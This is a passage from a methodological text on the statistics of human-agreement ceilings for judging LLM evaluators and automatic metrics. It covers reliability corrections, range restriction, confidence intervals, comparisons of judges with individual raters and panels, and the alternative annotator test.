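Forgetting the square root makes the ceiling too low. Chlapanis and colleagues define their human ceiling as the correlation between two independent panels and call it the most a noiseless model could reach. For the abstract words, the correlation was 0.924, so the real ceiling was √0.924, or 0.96. The error hardly matters there, because no model exceeded 0.38. It matters more in their other experiment, where people rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as how strongly a word relates to emotion. The average "ceiling" was 0.87 and the best model reached 0.76, which Chlapanis and colleagues describe as a gap of only about 0.1. With the square root, the ceiling is about 0.93 and the gap about 0.17.

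Overlapping samples make the estimated ceiling too high. Some researchers have estimated reliability by correlating the averages of a random half of the raters with those of the whole group, which includes that half. If the correlation between two separate halves is r, the correlation between one half and the whole is √[(1 + r)/2]. Even pure noise, with an r of 0, would score 0.71. When Cumlin tried this method on SOMOS, it gave a reliability of 0.716, although the test–retest correlation was 0.297. The first figure implies a ceiling of 0.85 and the second a ceiling of about 0.54, so a judge with a correlation of 0.50 would seem far from the limit when it was close to it.

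Correlating individual raters with an average that includes them causes a similar problem. Bavaresco and colleagues calculated upper bounds this way in their test of 11 language models. They simulated a single rater by picking one of the available ratings for each item, correlated those ratings with the panel's combined ratings, and averaged the correlations over 1,000 repetitions. If all raters are equally noisy, the expected result is √(ρ1/ρK), whereas the ceiling is √ρK. The table compares the two for three raters. Its last column shows the result when the average leaves out the rater being tested.

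| Single-rater reliability, ρ1 | One rater and a mean that includes them | Ceiling | One rater and the mean of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.76 |

The bound is too high when ratings are very noisy and too low when they are fairly reliable. With three raters, it equals the ceiling only when reliability is 0.25 or the ratings are perfect.

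The published bounds are close to the formula's predictions. In two of the translation datasets, three professional translators rated each item. For English to German, alpha was 0.50, so the formula predicts a bound of 0.82, and Bavaresco and colleagues report 0.81. For Chinese to English, alpha was 0.09, so the formula predicts 0.63, and they report 0.62. If alpha is a fair estimate of ρ1, the actual ceilings were about 0.87 for English to German and 0.48 for Chinese to English. GPT-4o's correlation on the Chinese to English data was 0.54, above the estimated ceiling, so alpha probably understates the reliability of those ratings, but this doesn't show that 0.62 is the correct limit.

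GPT-4o also exceeded a bound on a set of recipes, scoring 0.78 against a bound of 0.65. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that this can happen because the bounds are only estimates, but it can also happen without estimation error. The recipes' alpha was 0.41, which implies a ceiling of at least 0.82 for three or more raters, higher than GPT-4o's score.

Bavaresco and colleagues borrowed the bound from neuroscience, where it is used for a different comparison. In *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, a model's score is the average of its correlations with each person's data. No pattern can score higher than the suitably standardized average of everyone's data, so that average's score is a true upper limit. A judge of generated text is usually compared with the panel mean instead, and the limit doesn't apply to that comparison. Even in its original use, the limit is somewhat higher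 than the expected score of a perfect model, because the average includes the noise of the people it is tested on. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* therefore pairs it with a lower estimate, calculated by leaving out one person at a time.

*How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* also leaves out one person at a time, correlating each rater with the average of the others. It calls the result a ceiling and reports a second ceiling based on the ICC. Only the ICC figure, whose formula includes the necessary square root, can serve as a ceiling. The leave-one-out figure measures how well a typical person matches the group. A good judge can exceed it, and the language models' correlations with people's average ratings were often around or above it.

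A single rater's correlation with the consensus can be far below what a perfect judge could achieve. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, one rater's fluency scores correlated at 0.62 with the consensus of 80 raters, but a perfect judge could have reached 0.99.

### A confidence interval for the ceiling

The ceiling is an estimate from a sample of texts and raters, so it needs a confidence interval. The simplest way to get one is to resample the texts:

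1. Draw as many texts as the study has, with replacement, and keep each text's ratings together.
2. Calculate the ceiling for this new sample.
3. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the errors roughly follow a bell curve and every text has the same number of ratings, a formula can replace the resampling. It uses the ratio F = K · B/W, which equals 1/(1 − ρK). For the fluency of the 180 replies to hate speech, F is 1/(1 − 0.62), or about 2.63. Tables of the F distribution give a 95% interval from 2.63/1.28 to 2.63 × 1.29, or about 2.05 to 3.39. These correspond to reliabilities of 0.51 and 0.71, so the ceiling of 0.79 has an interval of about 0.72 to 0.84. The interval for opposition is narrower, 0.91 to 0.94, because its ratings are more reliable.

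Applying the same steps to both ends of a split-half correlation's interval gives an interval for the ceiling. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), workers rated responses to workplace tasks by how a manager would view them. The split-half correlation was 0.049, which becomes 0.093 after the Spearman–Brown step and gives a ceiling of about 0.30. The correlation's interval was 0.010 to 0.087, which gives a ceiling between 0.14 and 0.40. A judge with a correlation of 0.14 could therefore be anywhere from about a third of the ceiling to the ceiling itself.

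Variation between random splits shows how much a reliability estimate depends on the way the ratings are divided, so it can't replace this interval. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* reports an SD of 0.030 for its reliability estimate across 2,000 splits. Every split used the same images and ratings, so the SD doesn't show how much the estimate would change with new ones.

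Resampling texts also treats the raters as fixed, which is a weakness when a few people supplied most of the ratings, as with the 13 workers who rated the replies to hate speech. The neuroscience toolbox lets researchers resample people, test items or both, though it comes with a warning that its basic bootstrap tests are slightly optimistic. Resampling raters needs care because a worker drawn twice looks like two people in perfect agreement, which raises the estimated ceiling. With a small group, researchers can instead leave out one worker at a time and see how much the estimate changes.

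A judge's share of the ceiling needs its own interval, because the judge's correlation and the ceiling come from the same texts and tend to rise and fall together. Researchers can calculate both on each resampled set of texts and divide the correlation by the ceiling. For Vicuna's grading of the replies, most of the uncertainty in the share would come from the correlation, whose interval was 0.76 to 0.86, while the ceiling for the overall score was between about 0.90 and 0.94.

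## Why the ceiling depends on which texts are compared

A ceiling estimated on one set of texts doesn't carry over to another, even if the same people rate both sets equally carefully. The same amount of rating noise lowers the ceiling more when the texts are similar in quality, an effect statisticians call range restriction.

### How similar texts lower a correlation

Suppose a judge's score is the true score plus an error of the judge's own. That error has variance σd² and is unrelated to the true scores and to the raters' errors. The judge's expected correlation with the panel means is:

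r(J, Ȳ) = σT² / √[(σT² + σd²)(σT² + σe²/K)]

The formula gives the ceiling when σd² is 0, as it is for a perfect judge. In this invented example, the texts change while the error variance stays at 0.20 for the panel means and 0.50 for the judge's scores.

| | Mixed texts | Similar texts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true scores | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Ceiling | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Judge's correlation with panel means | 0.75 | 0.43 |
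| Judge's correlation with true scores | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The raters and the judge are as accurate as before, but the judge's correlation drops from 82% of the ceiling to 58%. The judge's errors, like the raters', now matter more because the differences between the texts are smaller. Dividing a correlation by the ceiling therefore corrects for rating noise but not for the whole effect of range restriction.

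Cumlin calculated ceilings for parts of a dataset when testing DNSMOS Pro, a program that predicts how people rate the quality of speech. Five people had rated each of 2,500 clips.

| Clips | Program's correlation | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 92% |
| Bandpass filtered (some frequencies removed) | 0.934 | 0.969 | 96% |
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 76% |
| Bursts of distortion | 0.392 | 0.701 | 56% |

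Cumlin interprets the lower ceilings as a sign of less reliable ratings, but the ceilings alone can't show whether people disagreed more about those clips or the clips sounded more alike. If people disagreed about the clean clips as much as about the rest, a ceiling of 0.816 means that the variance of the clean clips' true scores was about a fifth of the whole set's, which is plausible for recordings without distortion.

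Differences in ceilings can also hide a judge's weakness. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) found that translation metrics seemed to work about as well on unfamiliar subjects as on familiar ones, but this robustness largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for variation among the human annotators.

### The replies to hate speech, one generator at a time

Jones and colleagues calculated correlations across all 180 replies and separately across the 60 from each generator. The target in this table is the average of the workers' five aspect scores. The language-model judges also scored the aspects one at a time. These judges include Prometheus, an open model trained to grade text.

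| Judge | All replies | DialoGPT's | ChatGPT's | Vicuna's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.806 | 0.740 | 0.419 | 0.236 |
| Vicuna | 0.824 | 0.427 | 0.295 | 0.409 |
| Prometheus | 0.784 | 0.410 | 0.298 | 0.172 |
| ChatGPT | 0.664 | 0.435 | 0.174 | 0.266 |
| BERTScore | −0.099 | 0.308 | 0.140 | 0.229 |

All four language models did better on the full set than on any one generator's replies because the workers rated some generators much higher than others. The workers' averages were 3.05 ± 0.73 for DialoGPT, 4.62 ± 0.32 for ChatGPT and 4.43 ± 0.43 for Vicuna. The variance within generators averages 0.27, and the variance between their means is 0.49, so about 64% of the total variance lies between generators.

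A judge can therefore score well just by telling one weak generator from two strong ones. A program that gave all of DialoGPT's replies one score and all the others a higher one would correlate at about 0.80 with the workers' average, almost the same as GPT-4's 0.806. GPT-4 also ranked DialoGPT's replies well against one another, but readers can't tell this from the correlation for the full set.

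Mixing generators can also make a metric look worse. BERTScore, which compares a reply with a human-written one, correlated positively within each generator but negatively overall. DialoGPT was trained on the collection that the human-written replies came from, so its replies probably resembled them more closely than the better replies from ChatGPT and Vicuna did.

### How much of the drop is rating noise

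Jones and colleagues don't report the workers' agreement separately for each generator, so the ceilings below are estimates from the coin-tossing model in the previous section, again assuming three ratings per reply. The model describes single ratings, so it fits the workers' overall score better than the average of their ratings on five aspects. Within ChatGPT's replies, the ceiling for that average would be about 0.90 if a worker's errors on the five aspects were unrelated, but about 0.66 if they correlated at 0.5.

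The overall scores for ChatGPT's replies were 4.36 ± 0.60. The model gives:

W = 3 × [(4.36 − 1)(5 − 4.36) − 0.60²] / 11 ≈ 0.49

ceiling = √[(0.36 − 0.49/3) / 0.36] ≈ 0.74

The next table compares these ceilings with the correlations between GPT-4's average aspect score and the overall score. The "expected" column is a rough prediction of the effect of range restriction alone. It applies the formula to GPT-4's error variance from the full set, about 0.68, and each generator's smaller true variance.

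| Replies | Estimated ceiling | Expected correlation | GPT-4's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.93 | | 0.76 |
| DialoGPT's | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT's | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Vicuna's | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

For ChatGPT's replies, dividing 0.42 by 0.74 gives 0.57, so GPT-4 would have fallen well short of 1 even if the workers' averages had contained no noise. The rest of the shortfall is GPT-4's own error. That error was no larger than usual, since GPT-4 did slightly better than the formula predicted, but it mattered more because the differences GPT-4 had to detect were smaller.

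These ceilings are approximate. Across all the replies, the workers disagreed somewhat more than the model predicts, and raising its noise variance to match their alpha would lower the ceiling for ChatGPT's replies to about 0.70. The correlations are also uncertain because each is based on only 60 replies; the 95% interval for the Pearson correlation of 0.42 runs from about 0.18 to 0.61. The Spearman correlation for the same scores was only 0.20, so a few unusually poor replies may account for much of the Pearson correlation.

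GPT-4 did worse than expected only on Vicuna's replies, though chance could explain that gap too. Jones and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 underrated these replies because they were unlike its own writing. But underrating them all equally would not lower the correlation within the group, so this could explain the gap only if GPT-4 underrated some replies more than others.

The published tables may also contain a data error. GPT-4's and ChatGPT's average scores for Vicuna's replies differ by no more than 0.02 stars on any aspect, but by up to nearly a full star for the other two generators. When each judge gave a single overall score, all six of their published correlations for Vicuna's replies were identical to three decimal places. If ChatGPT's scores were entered as GPT-4's, we can learn little about GPT-4 from the 0.19, and GPT-4's correlation over all the replies is also affected.

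### Comparing whole systems

System-level comparisons average over many texts, which removes most of the rating noise. If raters' errors are independent, the mean of n texts with K ratings each has an error variance of σe²/(nK). For the overall score in the counter-narrative study, this is about 0.68/180, or 0.004, so each generator's mean has a typical error of 0.06 stars. The three means range from 2.04 to 4.36, so the ceiling is above 0.99.

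That ceiling is of little use with only three systems. Three points often fall close to a line by chance, so a Pearson correlation has to exceed 0.997 to be significant at the 5% level. Larger studies still have far fewer systems than texts. The translation data in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) cover 12 to 26 systems per language pair but 557 to 1,976 segments, the short passages that people rate. A correlation of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.67 to 0.97 with 12 systems, and 0.79 to 0.95 with 26.

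Averaging over texts also doesn't remove all of the raters' errors. Suppose ten workers rate every system, and their individual liking for a system's style varies with an SD of 0.3 points. Each system's mean then has an error variance of 0.09/10, or 0.009, however many texts they rate. If the systems' true means have an SD of 0.2, the ceiling can't exceed √(0.04/0.049), or 0.90. A preference that the whole crowd shares, such as for long replies, doesn't lower the ceiling, because it is part of the true score, and a judge with the same preference will agree better with the ratings.

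High system-level correlations can hide large differences between judges. Lai, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, studied systems that rewrite informal sentences as formal ones, or the reverse. Eight systems each rewrote 80 sentences, and two people rated every result. Two programs that classify sentences as formal or informal served as judges of style.

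| Classifier's accuracy on test sentences | Pearson correlation, systems | Pearson correlation, sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 94.4% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 58.6% | 0.93 | 0.33 |

The weaker classifier was not much better than chance on single sentences, but it seemed almost as good as the stronger one at comparing systems. With only eight systems, the interval for its correlation of 0.93 runs from about 0.65 to 0.99, so the study can't establish which classifier compares systems better.

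The 2025 WMT competition evaluated metrics at both levels. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, report these averages over 14 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems for each pair:

| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, prompted for a score | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref, based on OpenAI's o3 | 0.846 | 0.549 |
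| Claude 4, prompted for a score | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1, which compares meaning with a human translation | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF, which counts shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| Sentinel-src, which never sees the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

These figures are accuracies, not Pearson correlations. The system-level measure compares pairs of systems and scores how closely the statistical conclusion drawn from a metric, including its degree of certainty, matches the one drawn from human ratings. The segment-level measure compares translations of the same source text and gives credit for correctly predicted ties. A value of 0.5 therefore means different things in the two columns. The scores of Sentinel-src, a deliberately uninformed metric, roughly show the bottom of each scale.

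The human scores at the segment level were also very noisy, and the main results used only one annotation per translation, so averaging couldn't reduce the noise. But every metric was compared with the same human scores, so rating noise can't explain why Claude 4 scored so far below YiSi-1 on segments. Claude 4's errors on single translations must have largely canceled out over whole systems.

A team choosing between two translation systems needs the system-level column, while a team deciding which individual translations to publish needs the segment-level column. WMT (2026) kept both levels in its next competition.

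The choice of systems also mattered. Some translation systems had probably been tuned to score well on particular metrics. When Lavie and colleagues kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, the system-level accuracy of COMET-22, a metric trained on human ratings, rose from 0.709 to 0.770. The accuracy of Command R7B, a small language model, fell from 0.568 to 0.478. The human ratings of the remaining systems were the same in both comparisons.

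### When most of the texts are good

As generators improve, more of their texts score near the top of the scale. People disagree less about such texts, but the differences between texts can shrink faster than the disagreement, which lowers the ceiling. Suppose three people rate each text, and the coin-tossing model describes their votes. If true scores average 3.5 with an SD of 0.8, the ceiling is 0.84. If they average 4.8 with an SD of 0.15, the ceiling is 0.52, even though the noise variance of a single rating falls from 0.78 to 0.18.

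Lai and colleagues ranked the eight systems by human score and recalculated the judges' sentence-level correlations for smaller and smaller groups. The correlations for how well a rewrite kept the original meaning fell as the group narrowed to the best systems but stayed stable as it narrowed to the worst. One likely reason is that weak systems still produce a mixture of good and bad sentences. In the counter-narrative study, too, DialoGPT had the lowest average overall score but the largest spread.

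A judge's published correlation may therefore be a poor guide to how well it grades current systems. If researchers validated the judge on a mixture of old and new generators, much of its success may come from recognizing the old ones. That ability is still useful for filtering out bad text, but choosing between two strong systems requires a correlation calculated on texts of similar quality, along with the ceiling for those texts. A fall in the correlation from one year's test to the next doesn't show that the judge has become worse.

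Researchers can widen the range again by choosing harder tasks. For the 2025 competition, the organizers selected source texts they expected to be difficult to translate. People then rated only the half of the inputs for which the systems' translations differed most. Even so, Lavie and colleagues report that some translations were nearly perfect, most often in languages with plenty of training data. Harder texts make it easier to tell systems and judges apart, but a judge that does well on them may correlate less with human ratings on everyday texts, where the differences are smaller.

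## Comparing a judge with one person and with a panel

Suppose a judge correlates at 0.60 with the panel means, while pairs of raters correlate at only 0.50 with each other. The two figures aren't comparable, because the first compares the judge with an average of several ratings and the second compares one noisy rating with another. They therefore don't show that the judge has passed the human limit.

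### Why human–human agreement is not the ceiling

Two people's ratings have a covariance of σT², because their errors are unrelated. If all raters are equally noisy, each person's ratings have a variance of σT² + σe², so the correlation between two people is σT²/(σT² + σe²), which is the single-rater reliability, ρ1.

If one person is compared with the mean of K other people's ratings instead, the covariance is still σT², but the panel mean contains less noise than a single rating:

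r(one person, panel mean) = σT² / √[(σT² + σe²)(σT² + σe²/K)] = √(ρ1 · ρK)

This is the human-like bar, the correlation one more rater would reach. A perfect judge has no errors of its own, so it reaches the ceiling, √ρK. For a panel of three, the figures are:

| Single-rater reliability, ρ1 | Two people | One more person and the panel mean | Perfect judge and the panel mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
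| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

A judge's correlation with the panel means can exceed the correlation between two people even when the judge is less accurate than one person. If two people correlate at 0.35 (ρ1), a judge that correlates with the panel means at 0.40 exceeds that figure, but one more person would reach 0.46 and a perfect judge 0.79.

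A judge can also match one person more easily when people's ratings are noisy. One person's ratings correlate with the true scores at √ρ1, so a judge matches that person if its scores correlate with the true scores at least as strongly. The judge needs a correlation of 0.84 when ρ1 is 0.70, but only 0.45 when ρ1 is 0.20.

Uto calculated all three figures for two collections of student essays. ASAP has essays on eight prompts, and ELLIPSE has essays by English learners, with separate scores for six traits such as grammar and vocabulary. Two people scored each essay, and the target was the mean or sum of their scores. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa, averaged over prompts for ASAP and over traits for ELLIPSE. The correlation formulas approximate this kappa closely if a judge's scores have the same mean and spread as the target.

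| | ELLIPSE | ASAP |
|---|---|---|
| Human–human agreement | 0.501 | 0.754 |
| Human-like bar | 0.577 | 0.805 |
| Ceiling | 0.816 | 0.926 |
| BERT | 0.538 | 0.752 |
| Stronger published model | 0.685 (MTAA) | 0.817 (NPCR) |

Uto trained BERT, an older language model, on the scored essays. On ELLIPSE, it exceeded human–human agreement for five of the six traits but didn't reach the human-like bar for any of them. It had reached only about two-thirds of the real ceiling, but anyone who took human–human agreement for the ceiling would have concluded that it couldn't improve. On ASAP, BERT passed the human-like bar for three of the eight prompts.

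The stronger models average above the human-like bar on both collections, but Uto warns that their scores aren't strictly comparable with the ceilings or with BERT's. NPCR's developers appear to have used ASAP's official scores, which for five prompts are the higher or lower of the two ratings rather than their mean. MTAA's developers pooled the ELLIPSE essays and split them into new training and test sets.

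### How many people a judge is worth

"Better than one person" covers a wide range of judges. A more informative comparison is with the number of people whose average would be as accurate as the judge. The mean of k people's ratings correlates with the true scores at √ρk. Setting this equal to the judge's own correlation with the true scores, r, and solving the Spearman–Brown formula for k gives:

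k = r²(1 − ρ1) / [ρ1(1 − r²)]

For the workers' overall scores in the counter-narrative study, ρ1 is about 0.66 and the ceiling is 0.92, so the human-like bar is 0.75. Dividing each judge's correlation by the ceiling gives an estimate of that judge's r.

| Judge | Correlation with the panel means | Estimated r | Equivalent number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 0.815 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4 | 0.783 | 0.85 | 1.3 |
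| ChatGPT | 0.654 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

Vicuna was equivalent to nearly two workers and ChatGPT to about half of one. GPT-4's lead over a single worker could be due to chance, because the 95% interval for its correlation runs from about 0.72 to 0.83.

Unlike a correlation, k doesn't automatically fall when the texts are similar, because the variance of the true scores cancels out of the formula, leaving one person's error variance divided by the judge's. GPT-4's average aspect score correlated at 0.76 with the workers' overall score across all the replies but at only 0.42 within ChatGPT's replies. The rough ceilings estimated earlier put k at about 1.1 workers across all the replies and 1.2 within ChatGPT's.

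The speaking test with 80 trained raters had a ceiling of 0.99 for fluency, although pairs of raters correlated at only 0.39. The automatic scorer in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* combined measurements of pauses and speech rate with a language model's score. It reached 0.818 against the consensus of the 80 raters without any training on their ratings, which matches a panel of between three and four average raters.

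The raters varied in how closely they matched the consensus. Their average correlation with it was 0.62, but the median was 0.73, because some very inconsistent raters pulled the average down. The scorer beat 81% of the raters, including the one at the 75th percentile (0.80), but not the best one (0.88). Reporting only the average rater can make a judge look better than it would beside a good rater.

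### Simulated annotators and a persistent belief

The belief that human–human agreement limits automatic systems is common in machine learning, including for tasks where people choose labels rather than give ratings. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested it with simulations. Two simulated annotators sorted items into two classes. Each item had a number that determined the probability of an annotator choosing the positive class, and the actual label was drawn at random with that probability. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 items, half labeled by each annotator, and then labeled 100 new items that both annotators had labeled.

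F1 measures how well two sets of positive labels overlap. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators' F1 score against each other averaged 0.58, while the model's score against the annotators averaged 0.67. The model scored higher because it always chose the more likely label, whereas each annotator sometimes chose the less likely one.

Richie and colleagues then made the task harder. They gave the annotators different thresholds for a positive label, varied how random the labels were, hid some information from the model and made its choices random too. Model–human agreement still exceeded human–human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations of these conditions. In the other eight, the model lacked information that the annotators used, and in seven of those its choices were also random. Different thresholds increased the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator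 than the annotators were to each other.

The simulations are much simpler than grading text, but Richie and colleagues also cite 20 real systems, from six papers, that had exceeded human–human agreement. They argue that mistaking human–human agreement for a ceiling wastes expensive data. In 2015, for example, researchers introduced a new set of word pairs, SimLex-999, partly because automatic methods had reached human–human agreement on older sets such as WordSim-353. Yet Wong and Paritosh's reliability figures imply a ceiling of about 0.97 for WordSim's 13-person averages, so the old ratings could probably have distinguished between better methods too.

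A judge above the human-like bar predicts the panel's opinion better than one more person would. That is useful evidence for replacing one rater with the judge, but it doesn't show that the judge could replace the panel. Adding people to the panel cancels more of their individual errors, but a language model's errors are often reproducible, as Elangovan and colleagues stress.

A high score also does not show that a judge is right where the panel is wrong. For tasks with correct answers, *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows that accuracy against combined human labels can serve as a lower bound on accuracy against the unknown truth. Such a guarantee has to rule out shared mistakes, because a judge that copied all the panel's errors would score 100% against the panel's labels but lower against the truth.

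### The alternative annotator test

Comparing a judge's correlation with a human-like bar gives no clear rule for when the judge can replace a person. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer one. Their test compares the judge with each person in turn, using the remaining people as the standard:

1. At least three people rate a random sample of texts, and the judge rates the same texts.
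2. Leave out one person. For each text, measure how far that person's rating is from the other people's ratings, and how far the judge's is. For numerical ratings, the distance is the square root of the average squared difference. For categories, count the share of the other people who chose the same label.
3. Calculate the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close to the others as the person is, and the share on which the person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count toward both.
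4. Test whether the judge's share is larger than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The usual method is a paired t-test, with a different test for fewer than 30 texts.
5. Repeat this for every person, and correct the results for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

In the earlier example of three workers who rated a reply's fluency 2, 4 and 3, suppose the judge gives it a 3. To compare the judge with the first worker, we measure each one's distance from the other two workers' ratings, 4 and 3. The judge's distance is √[(1 + 0)/2], or 0.71, and the worker's is √[(4 + 1)/2], or 1.58, so the judge is closer. The judge is closer than the second worker by the same margin, and ties with the third, who gave the same rating.

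The allowance ε accounts for a judge being cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. A judge can pass even if it is worse than the person, as long as the difference is no more than the allowance. With an allowance of 0.2, for example, a judge that is at least as close on 70% of texts could pass against an expert who is at least as close on 80%.

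The choice of ε, the test's allowance, can decide whether a model passes. Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. The four models they examined at different values of ε passed on almost every dataset when it was above 0.3 and failed on nearly every dataset when it was below 0.05. Researchers should therefore choose ε before they see the results.

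With an allowance of 0.2, the best model on each dataset usually passed with fewer than 100 texts, if it passed at all. With an allowance of 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150. Researchers also need to know who gave each rating, and each person has to rate enough texts. The counter-narrative study would barely qualify, because its 13 workers averaged about 42 ratings each and some probably gave far fewer.

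At the suggested allowances, no model passed on the SummEval summaries when given only instructions. On a sample of 100 ratings by three experts, adding four examples to the prompt allowed three models to pass. The examples brought the models' use of the scale closer to the experts'. This matters because the test measures distance from people's actual ratings, so a judge that ranked every text perfectly could still fail if it scored them all a point too high.

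A judge can also pass the test without being able to tell texts apart. The experts gave 89% of the SummEval ratings for consistency a 5. Mistral-7B, a small model, also gave mostly 5s and passed on that criterion, but its correlation with the experts over all four criteria was only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest testing each criterion separately and giving rare ratings more weight.

Small panels limit the test as well. With three people, the standard for each comparison is a noisy average of only two ratings. If everyone's errors follow the same bell curve and there are no ties, even a judge that made no errors would be closer to that average than the person left out on only about 70% of texts. With ten people, the figure is 81%. Calderon and colleagues show that a judge gets the best possible result in their test by always giving the average of all the human ratings, including the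 noise in that average.

They also expect a judge to fail if the people disagree a lot or rate at random, since it is then hard to tell who is closer to the rest. With numerical ratings, however, a judge can still pass. Suppose three people choose ratings from 1 to 5 at random, and a judge gives every text a 3. When one person is left out, the judge is at least as close to the other two as that person is on 86% of texts, while the person is at least as close as the judge on only 46%, because a 3 is never far from the average of two random ratings. This judge would almost certainly pass on 50 texts, even with no allowance. Researchers therefore need to check that the ratings are reliable before they use the test, and should report the judge's correlation with the panel means beside the result.

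### How noisy ratings can flatter a judge

Noise can hide a judge's weaknesses in ordinary data too, not only in the extreme case of a judge that always gives a 3. Elangovan and colleagues demonstrated this by simulating two people's labels for each item, adding a random label from a program, and varying how often the two people agreed.

With two possible labels, a random program agrees with each of two people 50% of the time. When the people disagree about an item, the program's label must match one of them, and when they agree, it matches both half of the time. If the people disagree on half of all items, they also agree with each other 50% of the time, so the program looks as good as a person. If they disagree on only 10% of items, human agreement rises to 90% and the program stays at 50%.

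Elangovan and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in real data. They used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, five people had decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The judge was Claude Sonnet 3, an older model. It answered 20 times for each pair, and its most common answer became its label. The researchers grouped about 10,000 pairs by how many people had chosen the majority label.

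| Sentence pairs | Share of all pairs | Alpha between people | Alpha between judge and majority | Judge matches majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 82% |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 89% |
| Four agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 | 61% |

The judge's alpha compares its labels with the majority label of five people, which is less noisy than the single labels compared in the alpha between people. A judge as noisy as one person should therefore have scored well above 0.70. Over all the pairs, the judge seems to match the majority only slightly better than people match each other, and it got 11% of the labels wrong even where the people were unanimous.

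Elangovan and colleagues recommend always reporting results in groups like these, which is called stratification. For numerical ratings, researchers can group texts by the share of people who gave the median rating. They can then see where a judge fails, because an error on a text that everyone rated the same is hard to blame on the raters, while an apparent error on a disputed text may be a defensible minority view.

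The comparison on unanimous items is arguably unfair to the judge. Selecting the items on which all five people agreed forces the human alpha to be exactly 1.00, but it does not guarantee that the judge will agree with them. Even a very good sixth person would sometimes disagree with the five.

The published figures allow a fairer test, which leaves out one person at random and keeps only the pairs on which the other four agree. These include the 58% of pairs where all five people agreed. They also include a fifth of the pairs with one dissenter, those where the dissenter is the person left out, which make up another 5% of all pairs. The person left out therefore matches the four on 58 of every 63 pairs kept, or 92%. The judge matches the four on 89% of the unanimous pairs and 78% of the others, or 88% overall.

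The same calculation works for MNLI's second set of sentence pairs, which come from different kinds of text, and for SNLI, an older collection of the same type.

| Collection | Judge's shortfall on items where all five agree | Person left out matches the other four | Judge matches the other four | Judge's shortfall in the fairer test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, first set | 11 points | 92% | 88% | 4 points |
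| MNLI, second set | 10 points | 93% | 89% | 4 points |
| SNLI | 20 points | 91% | 80% | 11 points |

The objection is therefore partly right. Selection accounts for more than half of the judge's apparent shortfall on MNLI and nearly half on SNLI. With thousands of items, the rest is too large to be chance, so this judge was still worse than one more person on clear cases. The general remedy is to have one group of people select the clear items and to compare the judge with people outside that group.

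Stratification also needs a lot of data, because unanimous items can be rare. In SummEval, all three experts gave the same coherence rating to only 12% of the summaries. In one set of chatbot comparisons, people were unanimous on just 26 items. GPT-4 matched their choice on 85% of these, but its alpha was −0.05 because people preferred the same chatbot in 92% of them. Reporting the percentage of matches beside alpha prevents readers from mistaking the low alpha for a complete failure.

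### A test that models fail

Clearer human labels can reveal a gap that noise would hide. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-generated proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and was strongly confident about. That researcher's preference counts as the correct answer.

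To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues used scores from other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. They scored the same proposal higher as the first researcher did in 77% of pairs, excluding ties. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 60%, only slightly above what guessing could produce with so few pairs. All the other frontier models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

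The researchers' initial, unfiltered preferences between proposals on the same question agreed with those of others only 53% of the time. A model that guessed would have scored almost as well as a person against such labels. The 77% estimate also avoids the problem with unanimous items, because the people who supplied the comparison scores did not choose the pairs. It could still be slightly too high, because Baig and colleagues used the same scores to check that their filters increased agreement. They think it is more likely to be slightly too low, because the researchers used the five-point scale in different ways.

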